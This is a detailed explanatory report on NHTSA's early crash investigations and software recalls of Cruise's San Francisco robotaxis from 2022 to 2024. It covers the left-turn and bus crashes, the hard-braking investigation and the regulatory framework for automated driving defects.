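# NHTSA's early investigations and recalls of Cruise robotaxis, 2022–2023

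## Cruise's driverless service and the federal rules on vehicle defects

Cruise, a San Francisco subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors (GM), developed self-driving cars and ran them as taxis. In June 2022 it became the first company in California with a permit to charge passengers for rides in driverless cars. One of its cars crashed on 3 June 2022, and by April 2023 Cruise had filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, each after a single crash. In December 2022 NHTSA also opened an investigation, PE22-014, into Cruise cars that braked hard or stopped in traffic and stayed there. NHTSA closed it in August 2024. These cases are among the earliest in which NHTSA applied the law on vehicle defects to software that does all the driving.

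### The service and its permits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human to watch it. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the places, hours, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to drive. Cruise fitted its ADS to the Chevrolet Bolt, a small electric car that GM makes. Slides from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2022) list a fleet of 30 Bolts.

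Cruise's operating domain in mid-2022 was narrow. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), which granted the permit, describes service on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour. The cars did not operate in the dense downtown core, in lanes with light rail, or in heavy rain or fog. When it announced the permit, the CPUC also listed heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow as conditions in which the cars could not operate. Cruise could charge fares but could not combine strangers in one ride.

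Until February 2022, Cruise and its rival Waymo could carry passengers only as a test and without fares. That month the CPUC (2022) let both companies charge for rides with a safety driver, a person in the car who supervises the ADS and can take over.

Two state agencies had to approve a driverless service before it could charge fares. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) assessed the technology, issued the permit to deploy driverless cars on public roads, and approved the operational design domain. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for money, and its staff reviewed Cruise's plan for protecting riders, including how they would find the right car, get in and out, and reach Cruise staff during a ride. Either agency could suspend its permit at any time, and a DMV suspension would also suspend the CPUC permit.

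The division left room for argument over who was responsible for what. When San Francisco objected to Cruise's permit application, the company replied that the DMV was responsible for how its cars responded to emergency vehicles and the city for enforcing traffic rules. But San Francisco and other California cities pointed out that police seemed to have no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. The CPUC noted that the vehicle code was the DMV's responsibility and approved the permit.

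The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the service on little evidence and said so in its resolution. Self-driving cars had covered fewer than 2 million miles in the CPUC's pilot passenger programs, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of those miles. CPUC staff wrote that they could not describe the technology's net safety impact. The case for approval rested largely on the service's quiet hours, low speeds and small area. Cruise therefore needed the CPUC's approval before changing the service's hours, area, road types, speeds or permitted weather.

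San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles asked the CPUC to review any growth in the fleet beyond 30 cars. The CPUC declined to make such reviews automatic, but said that changes of scale might be important enough to need review. The number 30 is therefore not a reliable measure of how many Cruise cars were on the road. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) lists 80 systems running the software release involved in the June crash, based on the company's release records. In December 2022, Cruise asked to expand the driverless service itself, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145*.

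NHTSA had no part in these permits. GM and Cruise did need its advance permission for a different vehicle, which they wanted to deploy without a steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA's main power over the Bolts on San Francisco's streets was to act on defects, usually after something had gone wrong.

### From a crash report to a recall

Until 2021, NHTSA learned of problems through news reports, complaints from vehicle owners, voluntary disclosures by companies and some routine reporting by manufacturers. On 29 June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), when Cruise began charging for rides, a company had to report a crash if the automated driving system had been in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused property damage or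 injury. For the more serious crashes, the report was due within one day of the company learning of the crash, and an update was due after ten days, according to the law firm Buchalter (2023).

An event counts as a crash under the order only if there is a physical impact, but the impact need not involve the automated car. If a robotaxi brakes and contributes to a collision between two other vehicles, its operator must report it. The order does not require a report when a robotaxi brakes hard without anyone hitting anything, or when it stops in an intersection and blocks a bus for half an hour. NHTSA could learn of such events only from other sources or by asking Cruise.

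By 15 May 2022, about ten months into the order, 25 companies had reported 130 ADS crashes. Waymo, the transport operator Transdev, and Cruise had reported the most. Companies reported no injuries in 108 of the crashes and serious injury in one. When they reported damage to the automated vehicle, it was most often at the rear. These figures can't be used to rank the companies by safety, because the order does not require them to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. A company may also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public, as confidential business information, its account of the crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. The reports alert NHTSA to crashes, which it must then look into further.

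NHTSA can send investigators to establish the facts of a single crash, as it did after the crash of June 2022. Its Office of Defects Investigation handles suspected defects across a fleet, and the first formal stage is a preliminary evaluation. The office states the suspected problem and the vehicles or software concerned, and it can require the manufacturer to hand over records, including records of events that never became reportable crashes. It may close the case if it finds too little evidence of a defect or if the manufacturer has filed a recall that addresses the problem. Otherwise it can move to an engineering analysis, which is longer and more technically detailed. If NHTSA then believes there is a safety defect and the manufacturer still refuses to act, the agency can make a formal decision and order a recall, though manufacturers usually file one before then.

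A recall begins when the manufacturer files a report under Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the report, the manufacturer identifies the product, gives the number of units, describes the defect and the remedy, and lists the events that led it to conclude that a safety defect existed. It must file within five working days of reaching that conclusion, even if no investigation is open.

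### The test for a safety defect

The legal test requires a defect in a vehicle or its equipment that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the reporting order, restates the two dangers that the statute is meant to guard against: an unreasonable risk of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and an unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen. The test sets no minimum number of crashes or injuries, so one crash can be enough to reveal a defect. It also does not depend on who was most to blame for a particular collision, so a system can have a safety defect even if another driver was speeding.

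Federal defect rules cover software because NHTSA classes an ADS as "motor vehicle equipment". NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies that term to both prototype and production systems, and defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops such equipment, whether or not they sell it. In mid-2022, members of the public could not buy a car with an ADS. Cruise made the system and ran the fleet, so it had no customers to call back to a dealer, but it was still a manufacturer with equipment on public roads.

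Pony.ai, a self-driving start-up, was the first company to see how this worked in practice. In October 2021, a coding error in the handling of rounded numbers caused the ADS in one of its vehicles to wrongly detect a mismatch in location data and shut down while driving in California. Less than two and a half seconds later, the vehicle hit a street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) records that the company corrected the code that evening and had updated every affected vehicle by 29 October.

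On 24 February 2022 NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the company's automated driving system (ADS) had a safety defect and asked for a defect report, which Pony.ai filed on 3 March. The recall covered three vehicles, all of which had already been repaired, as NHTSA (2022) noted in its acknowledgement. It was the first recall of an ADS, as Hope (2022) reported in *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*. NHTSA evidently learned of the crash through the Standing General Order, since the agency's June 2022 summary includes, as an example, a prototype crash that led to an ADS recall. NHTSA also wrote to the company in that case to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

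A company must report a defect in software that was used on the road, even if it has already replaced that software. The filing publicly records which versions had the fault and what the company did about it, and it gives NHTSA a remedy to check. For a robotaxi fleet, this is most of what a recall does. Passengers might not notice the recall, and the cars can stay in service.

The word "voluntary", which companies tend to use for these recall filings, is accurate in that no one has ordered them, but it can mislead. *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) quotes NHTSA's view that the law required Cruise's first recall. Cruise filed that recall about two months after it had updated the software.

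### How the reporting order changed

NHTSA has amended the Standing General Order three times. The first amendment came in August 2021, before Cruise's paid service began, and the second took effect on 15 May 2023, while PE22-014 was open. The second amendment's main changes included a new five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and a revised definition of when a system counts as engaged (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

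The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, eased the reporting requirements for companies. They now have five days to report an ADS crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being struck, sets off an air bag, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. A company must report any other ADS crash by the 15th of the following month if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000, or if its own vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

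This last rule would remove some of the evidence about hard braking. Suppose a robotaxi brakes sharply for no good reason and the car behind bumps it, causing $800 of damage and no injuries. In 2022 the operator had to report that crash. Under the present rule it does not, because the robotaxi was the vehicle struck. NHTSA reasoned in its May 2026 notice that minor collisions are less likely to yield information it can act on, and that it still has complaints and news reports. It also declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on industry. The agency is keeping the order in its current form and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

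### The crash of October 2023 and the end of the service

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company halted driverless operations nationwide. On 16 October NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation, PE23-018, into whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians. In November Cruise recalled 950 units of its software because the car might try to leave the traffic lane after some collisions when it should stay still. Cruise (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Production of software with this subsystem began in October 2021 (Cruise, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report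 23E-086*, 2023), before the paid service and every case described in the following sections. For PE23-018 Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), five of these were collisions, three with injuries, and the car had taken avoiding action in all five. Cruise filed a further recall, of 1,194 units, in August 2024 (Cruise, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, 2024). GM announced that December that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. NHTSA closed PE23-018 on 14 January 2025, when no Cruise system was operating on public roads.

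## What two single crashes showed: the left-turn and bus recalls

Each of Cruise's early recalls followed a crash in which its automated driving system (ADS) wrongly predicted another vehicle's movement. On 3 June 2022, a Cruise car stopped in the middle of a left turn because its ADS predicted that an oncoming car would turn right, but the oncoming car continued straight and hit it. On 23 March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus because its ADS predicted that the bus would keep moving. Nearly all public information about how the software failed comes from Cruise's own filings.

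### The crash at Geary Boulevard and Spruce Street

The June 2022 crash happened at 11 p.m., the day after the CPUC granted Cruise its permit. Cruise had not yet begun to charge fares, and three adults were riding in the back seats with no safety driver. Cruise described the crash in a report to the California DMV, which the AI Incident Database holds as *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022). The car was heading east on Geary Boulevard. It entered the left-turn lane, signaled, and began turning onto Spruce Street on a green light. This was an unprotected left turn, meaning that it crossed oncoming traffic without a green arrow.

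At the same time, a Toyota Prius was heading west on Geary in the rightmost lane, which is for buses and vehicles turning right. Cruise put its speed at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), which the company attached to its recall form, the ADS predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car. The reflexive planner, a safety feature that ordered emergency braking when it predicted a collision, then braked hard. The car stopped before it had finished its turn. This left the Prius room to turn right, but the back of the Cruise car was in the way of traffic going straight. The Prius left the turn lane, went straight, and hit the car's right rear door, panel and wheel.

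Paramedics took one of the Cruise passengers to hospital with injuries that were not life-threatening. They treated the Prius driver and a passenger at the scene, according to police statements in Creative Collaboration's *Cruise passenger was taken to hospital following self-driving crash* (2022). The Prius was being used for Uber. Police issued no citation.

Accounts of the Prius's speed differ. The DMV report, as reproduced in the AI Incident Database, and the recall filing both give about 40 mph. A TechCrunch story quoted in the investors' forum thread *$GM* gives about 45 mph, though it appears to draw on the same DMV report. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates recent self-driving car crash involving GM-backed Cruise* also puts the Prius at 20 mph over the limit. All of these figures seem to come from Cruise. The passage Cruise quotes from the police report gives no number and says only that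 the Prius was going faster than was reasonable or prudent.

The DMV report says the car stopped "due to the oncoming Toyota Prius" and doesn't mention the prediction or the hard braking. When the crash became public in July, a Cruise spokesperson declined to say why the car had stopped, according to an Automotive News story in the AI Incident Database's *Cruise self-driving crash in San Francisco resulted in injuries; NHTSA investigating* (2022). Cruise explained the stop in its recall filing, almost three months after the crash.

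### NHTSA's special crash investigation

In July 2022 NHTSA said it had opened a special crash investigation. Shepardson reported that this was the first such investigation to involve Cruise, and that by then NHTSA had opened 45 since 2016 into crashes thought to involve automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA (2022) describes data collection in these investigations as voluntary. The agency said the cases form an "anecdotal data set" for studying unusual crashes from an engineering perspective, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Car Crash Under Review*. Cruise told the same outlet that NHTSA had not opened a "formal investigation" and had only collected routine information. NHTSA indeed had no defect investigation open on Cruise at that point.

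NHTSA appears never to have published a result. An independent reconstruction could have settled how fast the Prius was going and whether it began to swerve before or after the Cruise car stopped. Cruise declined to release video of the crash.

### The first recall

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the Standing General Order required. It then stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and shrank the area where they operated, though McFarland (2022), in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, noted that the company did not say when. On 6 July, 33 days after the crash, Cruise installed new software on the whole fleet and gradually allowed the turns again. The recall, 22E-072, came after these changes, and Cruise dated the attached report 26 August and the official form 29 August. The 80 recalled systems had been running software released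 on 13 May.

Cruise called the filing voluntary. According to its attached report, NHTSA "suggested that the appropriate mechanism for disseminating this information to the public" was a recall notice, and Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". The account of events on the official form stops just before this passage and refers readers to the attachment. NHTSA was firmer in public, saying that the law required the filing.

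Cruise and NHTSA also described the defect differently. On Cruise's form, the defect entry mostly describes a hard brake that the ADS judged necessary to avoid a severe front-end collision. The wrong prediction appears under "safety risk", where Cruise says that the ADS may fail to predict, or react enough to, a sudden change of path by a road user who is speeding and misusing a lane. The cause entry reads "NR", for "not reported". NHTSA's summary, which Carrier Management quotes, includes the wrong prediction and the weak reaction but omits the speeding and the misuse of the lane. Under NHTSA's wording, a driver obeying the law could also have exposed the fault.

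One of Cruise's two defenses was that the police found the Prius driver to be the "party at most fault". But the legal test for a defect does not depend on who was to blame, and an automated driving system has to handle drivers who speed and use the wrong lane.

Cruise also argued that its car had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to end in a serious collision. That argument depends on how likely the Prius was to turn right. A car cannot turn right at an ordinary street corner at 40 mph, because a curve with a radius of 10 meters would require more than 3 g of sideways acceleration, and ordinary tires can hold about 1 g. The Prius would have had to slow down a great deal first, so a right turn became less likely the longer it kept its speed. Cruise's filing does not give the distance to the Prius when the Cruise car braked, so outsiders cannot tell when the ADS should have stopped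 predicting a right turn.

Also, the car had to choose between two risks only because it had already begun to turn. Templeton (2022), in *Cruise ‘Recalls’ Robotaxis After Crash, But The Recall Is The Wrong Mechanism*, thinks the ADS probably predicted that the Prius would slow for its own turn and leave enough time. If so, the car could have avoided the crash by waiting, or by finishing the turn without stopping. Cruise conceded something similar when it wrote that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision, but its spokeswoman declined to tell McFarland what the car could have done differently.

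In the Automotive News story, Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised another possibility, that the Prius driver had meant to turn right and then swerved to avoid the stationary Cruise car. If so, the "sudden" change of path that Cruise blamed for the crash was partly a response to its own car's stop. Templeton thought it more likely that the driver had always intended to go straight. Cruise's filing puts the braking before the lane change, which fits both versions.

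Templeton also objected to using a recall at all, arguing that almost every software update fixes some safety problem, so a formal filing for each would be unworkable. He did want companies to report crashes and their fixes, but through a simpler process. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told McFarland that Cruise deserved credit for treating this update as a recall. The case gives some support to Smith's view, since the recall filing made the reflexive planner's part in the crash public.

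### One crash in 123,560 turns

Cruise wrote that only one such incident had occurred in over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. A single event is a weak basis for estimating a rate. If such events happen independently and at a constant rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% interval for the expected number, given one observed event, is 0.0253 to 5.57. Over 123,560 turns, that corresponds to a rate between 1 in 4.9 million and 1 in 22,000, a range of about 220-fold.

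At the higher rate, Cruise would have expected five or six such crashes in the same number of turns, with a 2.5% chance of one or none. At the lower rate, it would have had a 2.5% chance of at least one. The data are consistent with any rate between these two.

Cruise's denominator is also a problem, because most left turns don't involve a speeding car that goes straight on from a right-turn lane, and so they are little evidence of how the ADS handles such a car. If the fleet had met 10 such drivers in its 123,560 turns, the ADS would have failed once in 10 attempts, rather than once in 123,560. Cruise did not say how many it had met, or how many of the turns its cars had made with the recalled software, which had been on the road for only three weeks when the crash happened.

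Cruise said in September 2022 that it had driven about 300,000 miles without a safety driver in San Francisco. Templeton compared one injury crash in perhaps 250,000 miles with a human average of about one in a million, and called the result "not a great omen". The same calculation gives an interval from one crash in 45,000 miles to one in 9.9 million. That interval includes the human average, so the crash could not show whether Cruise's cars were more or less dangerous than human drivers.

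### The Muni bus

The March 2023 crash was simpler because nobody else had done anything wrong. A driverless Cruise car was following a San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (Muni) bus on Haight Street. The bus pulled out from a stop into the car's lane and then halted. The car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph. The car had no passengers, according to the company statement in The Robot Report, and nobody reported an injury. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* called the damage minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate. Cruise described the bus's behavior as "reasonable and predictable".

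The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three conditions for the error. First, the ADS had to detect both sections. The bus then had to move so that its rear section completely hid the front one. Finally, the bus had to slow down close to the Cruise car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing from view.

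On Haight Street, the ADS kept estimating that the hidden front section of the bus was moving forward, and it predicted that the rear would follow, as the rear of a jointed bus normally does. But the rear, which was in plain view, was slowing down. Because the ADS relied on its estimate for the front, it began to brake too late. A simpler model that treated the visible rear of the bus as a single object might have avoided this particular mistake.

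Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023, 70 days before the crash. The company reported the crash to NHTSA one day later and updated the fleet two days later, on 25 March. It decided on 29 March to file a recall covering 300 systems and dated the form 3 April. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023), the letter acknowledging the recall, describes the problem more broadly than Cruise did, as wrong predictions about articulated vehicles "such as buses and tractor trailers".

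Cruise again described the filing as voluntary. But its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) mentions no suggestion from NHTSA, and this time the company blamed its software and did not fault another driver. Cruise also predicted that such recalls would become common, because a company can improve a whole fleet at once.

### Two wrong predictions

At Geary and Spruce, the ADS had to judge what a driver intended, and it seems to have given too much weight to the lane the driver was in. On Haight Street, it had to judge how a bus was moving, and it relied on a model of how the bus's two halves move together. Quicker braking might have prevented the Haight Street crash, where the car braked too late, but it would not have helped in the left turn, where the car braked hard and stopped in a dangerous place.

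In both crashes, though, the ADS could have used evidence against its prediction: the Prius was moving too fast to turn, and the back of the bus was slowing. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, blamed faulty software for both crashes in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). That is a fair description of the bus crash, but it leaves out the Prius driver's share of the blame for the left-turn crash.

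Only Cruise could explain these errors in detail, because witnesses and police officers cannot see what a car's software predicted. The company's admissions are fairly strong evidence because they went against its interest. They establish that these failures happened, which software versions were involved and roughly how the predictions went wrong.

Cruise's reassurances are weaker evidence. After each crash, it wrote that the scenario would not recur with the new software. For the bus crash, it said that extensive simulation had shown similar collisions to be extremely unlikely, but it gave no figures from the simulations. It also said its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another such collision. In its letter on the bus recall, NHTSA acknowledged the filing and restated the problem and remedy, but did not report testing the fix.

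Cruise also called each crash a "singular incident", but almost any crash is singular if described in enough detail. For the bus crash, Cruise's list included the vehicles' positions, the car's speed, the order in which the bus's two sections came into view and the timing of the bus's braking. A search for other crashes that match every item will probably find none, even if the ADS often relies on a prediction for too long. A better test would count how often Cruise cars braked hard or reacted late without hitting anything, and would include the danger to traffic behind them, which Cruise addressed in recall 24E-067 in 2024. Neither early recall filing contains such a count.

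## What crash reports and vehicle data showed about hard braking

In PE22-014, the investigation it opened on 12 December 2022, NHTSA asked Cruise for a count of hard-braking incidents. The braking part of the investigation began with three crashes that Cruise had reported under the Standing General Order. In each, another road user came up quickly behind a Cruise car, the ADS braked hard in response, and the road user hit the back of the car. Two of the crashes caused an injury. All three Cruise cars had a safety driver.

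NHTSA estimated that 242 vehicles were involved. It said it would assess how common such braking was and its "safety logic", meaning whether a car had a good reason to brake in response to someone behind it.

### The three crashes

NHTSA's opening summary lists the crashes by report number (30412-2588, 30412-3748 and 30412-3801) but gives no dates or places. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM’s Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues*, the agency's crash database showed that one of the injured people was a cyclist who was seriously hurt in March 2022.

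Cruise's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the same outlet that in every case the car was responding to "aggressive or erratic" behavior and trying to reduce the severity of a collision. He said police had issued no tickets in any of the crashes. The lack of tickets is weak evidence about the braking, and it doesn't support Cruise's account of the other road users either, since police evidently didn't ticket them.

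The safety drivers did not prevent these crashes, and probably could not have. A safety driver can take over from a car that is drifting or hesitating, but hard braking from city speed lasts only about three seconds. By the time a person notices the braking and judges it unnecessary, the car has lost much of its speed.

### Cruise's 700,000 miles

*U.S. opens safety probe into autonomous driving system in GM's Cruise vehicles* (Shepardson, 2022) quotes Cruise's claim that it had driven nearly 700,000 "fully autonomous" miles without a death or life-threatening injury. Pusateri compared this with the more than 40,000 people who die on American roads each year.

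Cruise's 700,000 miles are far too few to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 40,000 traffic deaths a year come to one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 0.009 deaths over 700,000 miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 99% chance of having no deaths over that distance, and a fleet 100 times as deadly would still have a 42% chance. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, Cruise would have needed about 240 million miles without a death, more than 300 times as many as it had.

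Life-threatening injuries are more common than deaths, so a record without any is somewhat more informative. But Cruise gave no human rate for comparison, and a national average would include highways and country roads as well as city streets.

If "fully autonomous" meant that nobody was at the wheel, as seems likely, the 700,000 miles did not include the driving during which the three crashes happened.

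### What NHTSA asked for

NHTSA then sent Cruise a long request for data, due by 28 February 2023. Failing to answer fully could cost the company up to $24,423 per violation per day.

In its letter, NHTSA asked for two monthly counts covering June 2021 to December 2022. The first was the number of times the ADS braked with a peak deceleration above 0.4 g (3.924 m/s²). The second was the number of "subject incidents", in which the ADS braked that hard at least partly because of a road user whose front end was not ahead of the Cruise car's front end when braking began. This definition includes road users alongside the car as well as those behind it. NHTSA also asked for the miles driven each month, with and without a safety driver, so that it could calculate rates.

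A deceleration of 0.4 g is firm braking, but a car on a dry road can brake about twice as hard. At a constant 0.4 g, a car traveling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) stops in about 2.8 seconds and 16 meters. Because the threshold applied to peak deceleration, braking that reached 0.4 g only briefly also counted.

Braking in response to someone approaching from behind usually increases the danger. For example, a motorcyclist doing 35 mph, 11 meters behind a robotaxi doing 25 mph, would have 2.5 seconds to slow down or steer around it if the robotaxi held its speed. A rider who did neither would hit it with a speed difference of 10 mph. If the robotaxi braked at 0.4 g, the rider would have only 1.5 seconds, about as long as many people take to react, and the speed difference at impact would rise to about 23 mph.

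Braking for a road user approaching from behind can make sense. An overtaking driver may be about to cut in, in which case braking early opens a gap. A cyclist coming up on the right may be about to cross the path of a car turning right. Whether the braking made sense therefore depends on where the ADS predicted the other road user would go, and on its confidence in that prediction.

For each subject incident in 2022, NHTSA asked Cruise for video and data logs starting 30 seconds beforehand. It also requested the measured track and predicted path of every road user that had influenced the decision to brake, along with the system's statistical confidence in those predictions. Investigators could use these records to compare the automated driving system's predictions with what happened, including in the many incidents without a collision. In its letter, NHTSA also asked how Cruise had searched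 for the incidents, which matters because a narrow search will find few of them.

### Ten crashes and 7,632 braking events

NHTSA closed the case on 20 August 2024. Its closing summary lists 7,632 hard braking events and ten crashes that NHTSA determined Cruise vehicles had contributed to. Four of the ten crashes involved a vulnerable road user, and all four caused an injury. NHTSA had also collected data from five other automated vehicle operators, but the summary gives no results from them.

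The three original crashes are among the ten. Two of the other seven have report numbers lower than 30412-3748, which is one of the original three. If report numbers rise with time, as they appear to, NHTSA already had those two reports when it opened the case but had not counted them as examples of the problem.

NHTSA selected the 7,632 hard-braking events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". A car that stopped hard for a child running into the road would count just like one that stopped for nothing. The events came from Cruise's vehicle data, although ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise autonomous* calls them "reports of hard braking", which makes them sound like complaints. The summary does not give the period or mileage the events cover, or specify whether they include all braking above 0.4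 g or only braking for road users who were not ahead.

Ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events is a rate of 0.13%, or one crash for every 763 events. This rate doesn't measure the risk of a crash when a Cruise car brakes for no good reason, because the events include an unknown number in which braking was right and may have prevented a crash. They must also include many with nobody close behind, where even unnecessary braking could not have caused a rear-end collision. If, say, only one event in 20 had a road user close behind, the ten crashes would come from about 380 events, a rate of 2.6%.

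It's also unclear whether all ten crashes are among the 7,632 events. NHTSA's table lists 7,626 incidents from Cruise and ten from crash reports under the Standing General Order, which add up to 7,636. The total of 7,632 means that NHTSA removed four duplicates, so only four of the ten crash reports matched an incident on Cruise's list. But the table's row for crashes shows ten from Cruise, ten from the crash reports and ten in total, as if all of them matched. NHTSA does not explain the difference. Perhaps Cruise gave it information on all ten crashes but left six out of the list of braking events because they fell outside the period or below the threshold.

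A useful measure would be the number of inappropriate braking events per mile, compared with the rates for other operators and human drivers. NHTSA had asked for much of the data it needed to calculate such rates, but published none.

### The three causes in the recall

The case ended in recall 24E-067, which covered Cruise's whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles and every software version before 14 May 2024, when the company resumed supervised driving. Cruise described the defect as unexpected braking, "in rare circumstances", when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind, and gave three ways this could happen.

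First, the ADS could wrongly predict where a road user close behind was about to go. For example, it might predict that a cyclist who means to pass on the left will swerve into the car's side. A similar error led to the hard braking in the June 2022 left turn.

The second cause was a loss of sensor precision when another road user was very close. Cruise did not say which sensors were affected. In general, a sensor that detects only part of a nearby object can misjudge its outline. When the gap is a meter or two, a small error in position or direction can make a near pass look like a collision.

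The third was a mistaken response to a supposed danger ahead, unrelated to the road user behind. Such braking would fall outside NHTSA's definition of a subject incident, though it would still appear in the broader count of all braking above 0.4 g.

Cruise did not say how many crashes each cause accounted for. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the official form for the recall, lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported". Cruise described the remedy only as updates to perception, prediction and planning, made throughout 2023 and during its pause in operations from 26 October 2023 to 13 May 2024. Cruise had traced its left-turn and bus crashes to particular software releases, but this recall covers almost three years of software, so outsiders cannot tell when each fault appeared or which update fixed it.

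At a meeting on 17 July 2024, NHTSA asked Cruise to file a recall so that the agency could close the case. Cruise filed one to resolve the investigation, but wrote that it "does not agree with NHTSA's conclusion". The company had found eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that "may be related" to the defect, while NHTSA had counted ten. Neither has said which two crashes account for the difference. NHTSA used stronger wording, saying that the vehicles contributed to the crashes, but this does not mean that their braking was the only cause.

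Cruise's main argument, made to NHTSA in February 2024, was that its cars braked unexpectedly at a rate "much lower than a human driver", based on the available data on human driving. This may be true, but the filing gives neither the rates nor the datasets. The comparison also depends on which braking counts as unexpected, and a rule that works on an automated car's logs may not work on recordings of human drivers, which contain no predicted paths. People also brake hard for different reasons, often because they noticed something ahead too late. Even if people brake unexpectedly more often than Cruise's cars overall, they may do so less often in response to someone approaching from behind, when braking does the most harm.

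When NHTSA closed the case, it cited the recall, its own analysis and Cruise's data showing less hard braking after the updates, but it did not publish the size of the reduction. Cruise had blamed other people's driving in its 2022 reply, but in its 2024 recall filing it acknowledged errors in its own system's predictions and sensing. Both could have contributed to the same crash.

### How common rear-end crashes are

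Rear-end crashes are the most common kind of crash reported for automated vehicles. They made up 31% of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles that companies reported from July 2021 to June 2025, according to *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a presentation by NHTSA staff (Espeland, 2026). The presentation does not report how often the automated vehicle was in front. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the other party struck the automated vehicle 94% of the time.

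California's crash reports show a similar pattern. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, used a language model to sort reports from 2014 to 2026. The largest group was rear-end crashes in which the automated vehicle had stopped (266 crashes, or 27.4%). About a quarter of the reports came from Cruise. Pokorny and Høye had earlier found that rear-end collisions and collisions with vulnerable road users made up a larger share of California reports in the first half of 2022 than in 2021. The cyclist was injured during those six months, in March 2022.

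None of these figures shows how many rear-end crashes followed needless braking. A car can stop for a red light and be hit by an inattentive driver. Waymo's cars had 20 crashes in their first million driverless miles, and in one, a vehicle stopped behind a Waymo car moved forward into its bumper, according to an article reposted by Newsio (2023). The companies write the California reports themselves, and a report that says only that a car "stopped" doesn't show whether it needed to. Alam and colleagues found that the reports captured the broad type of crash well but often lacked finer detail about how the vehicles interacted.

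Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that automated cars had rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of cars driven by people. A later study by Cummings, described in Land Line, argues that companies are quick to blame "inattentive following" when sudden braking has caught the driver behind off guard. The doubled rate needs some caution because companies had to report minor bumps that human drivers often settle or ignore, which inflates the automated rate. But her view that the cars' braking is at fault fits the causes that Cruise listed in its recall.

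### The Zoox case

NHTSA found a similar fault at Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. On 10 May 2024 the agency opened an investigation after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox test cars that had braked suddenly. NHTSA described both riders' injuries as minor. Its request for data again covered hard braking events. IoT World Today's *Investigators Demand More Info on Amazon’s Self-Driving Vehicles* quotes NHTSA as calling the risk "particularly acute" for road users behind the cars.

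Zoox described both crashes in a March 2025 recall filing. In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, its car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist to one side just as a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind a Zoox car and crossed from the left of its lane to the right. The ADS wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

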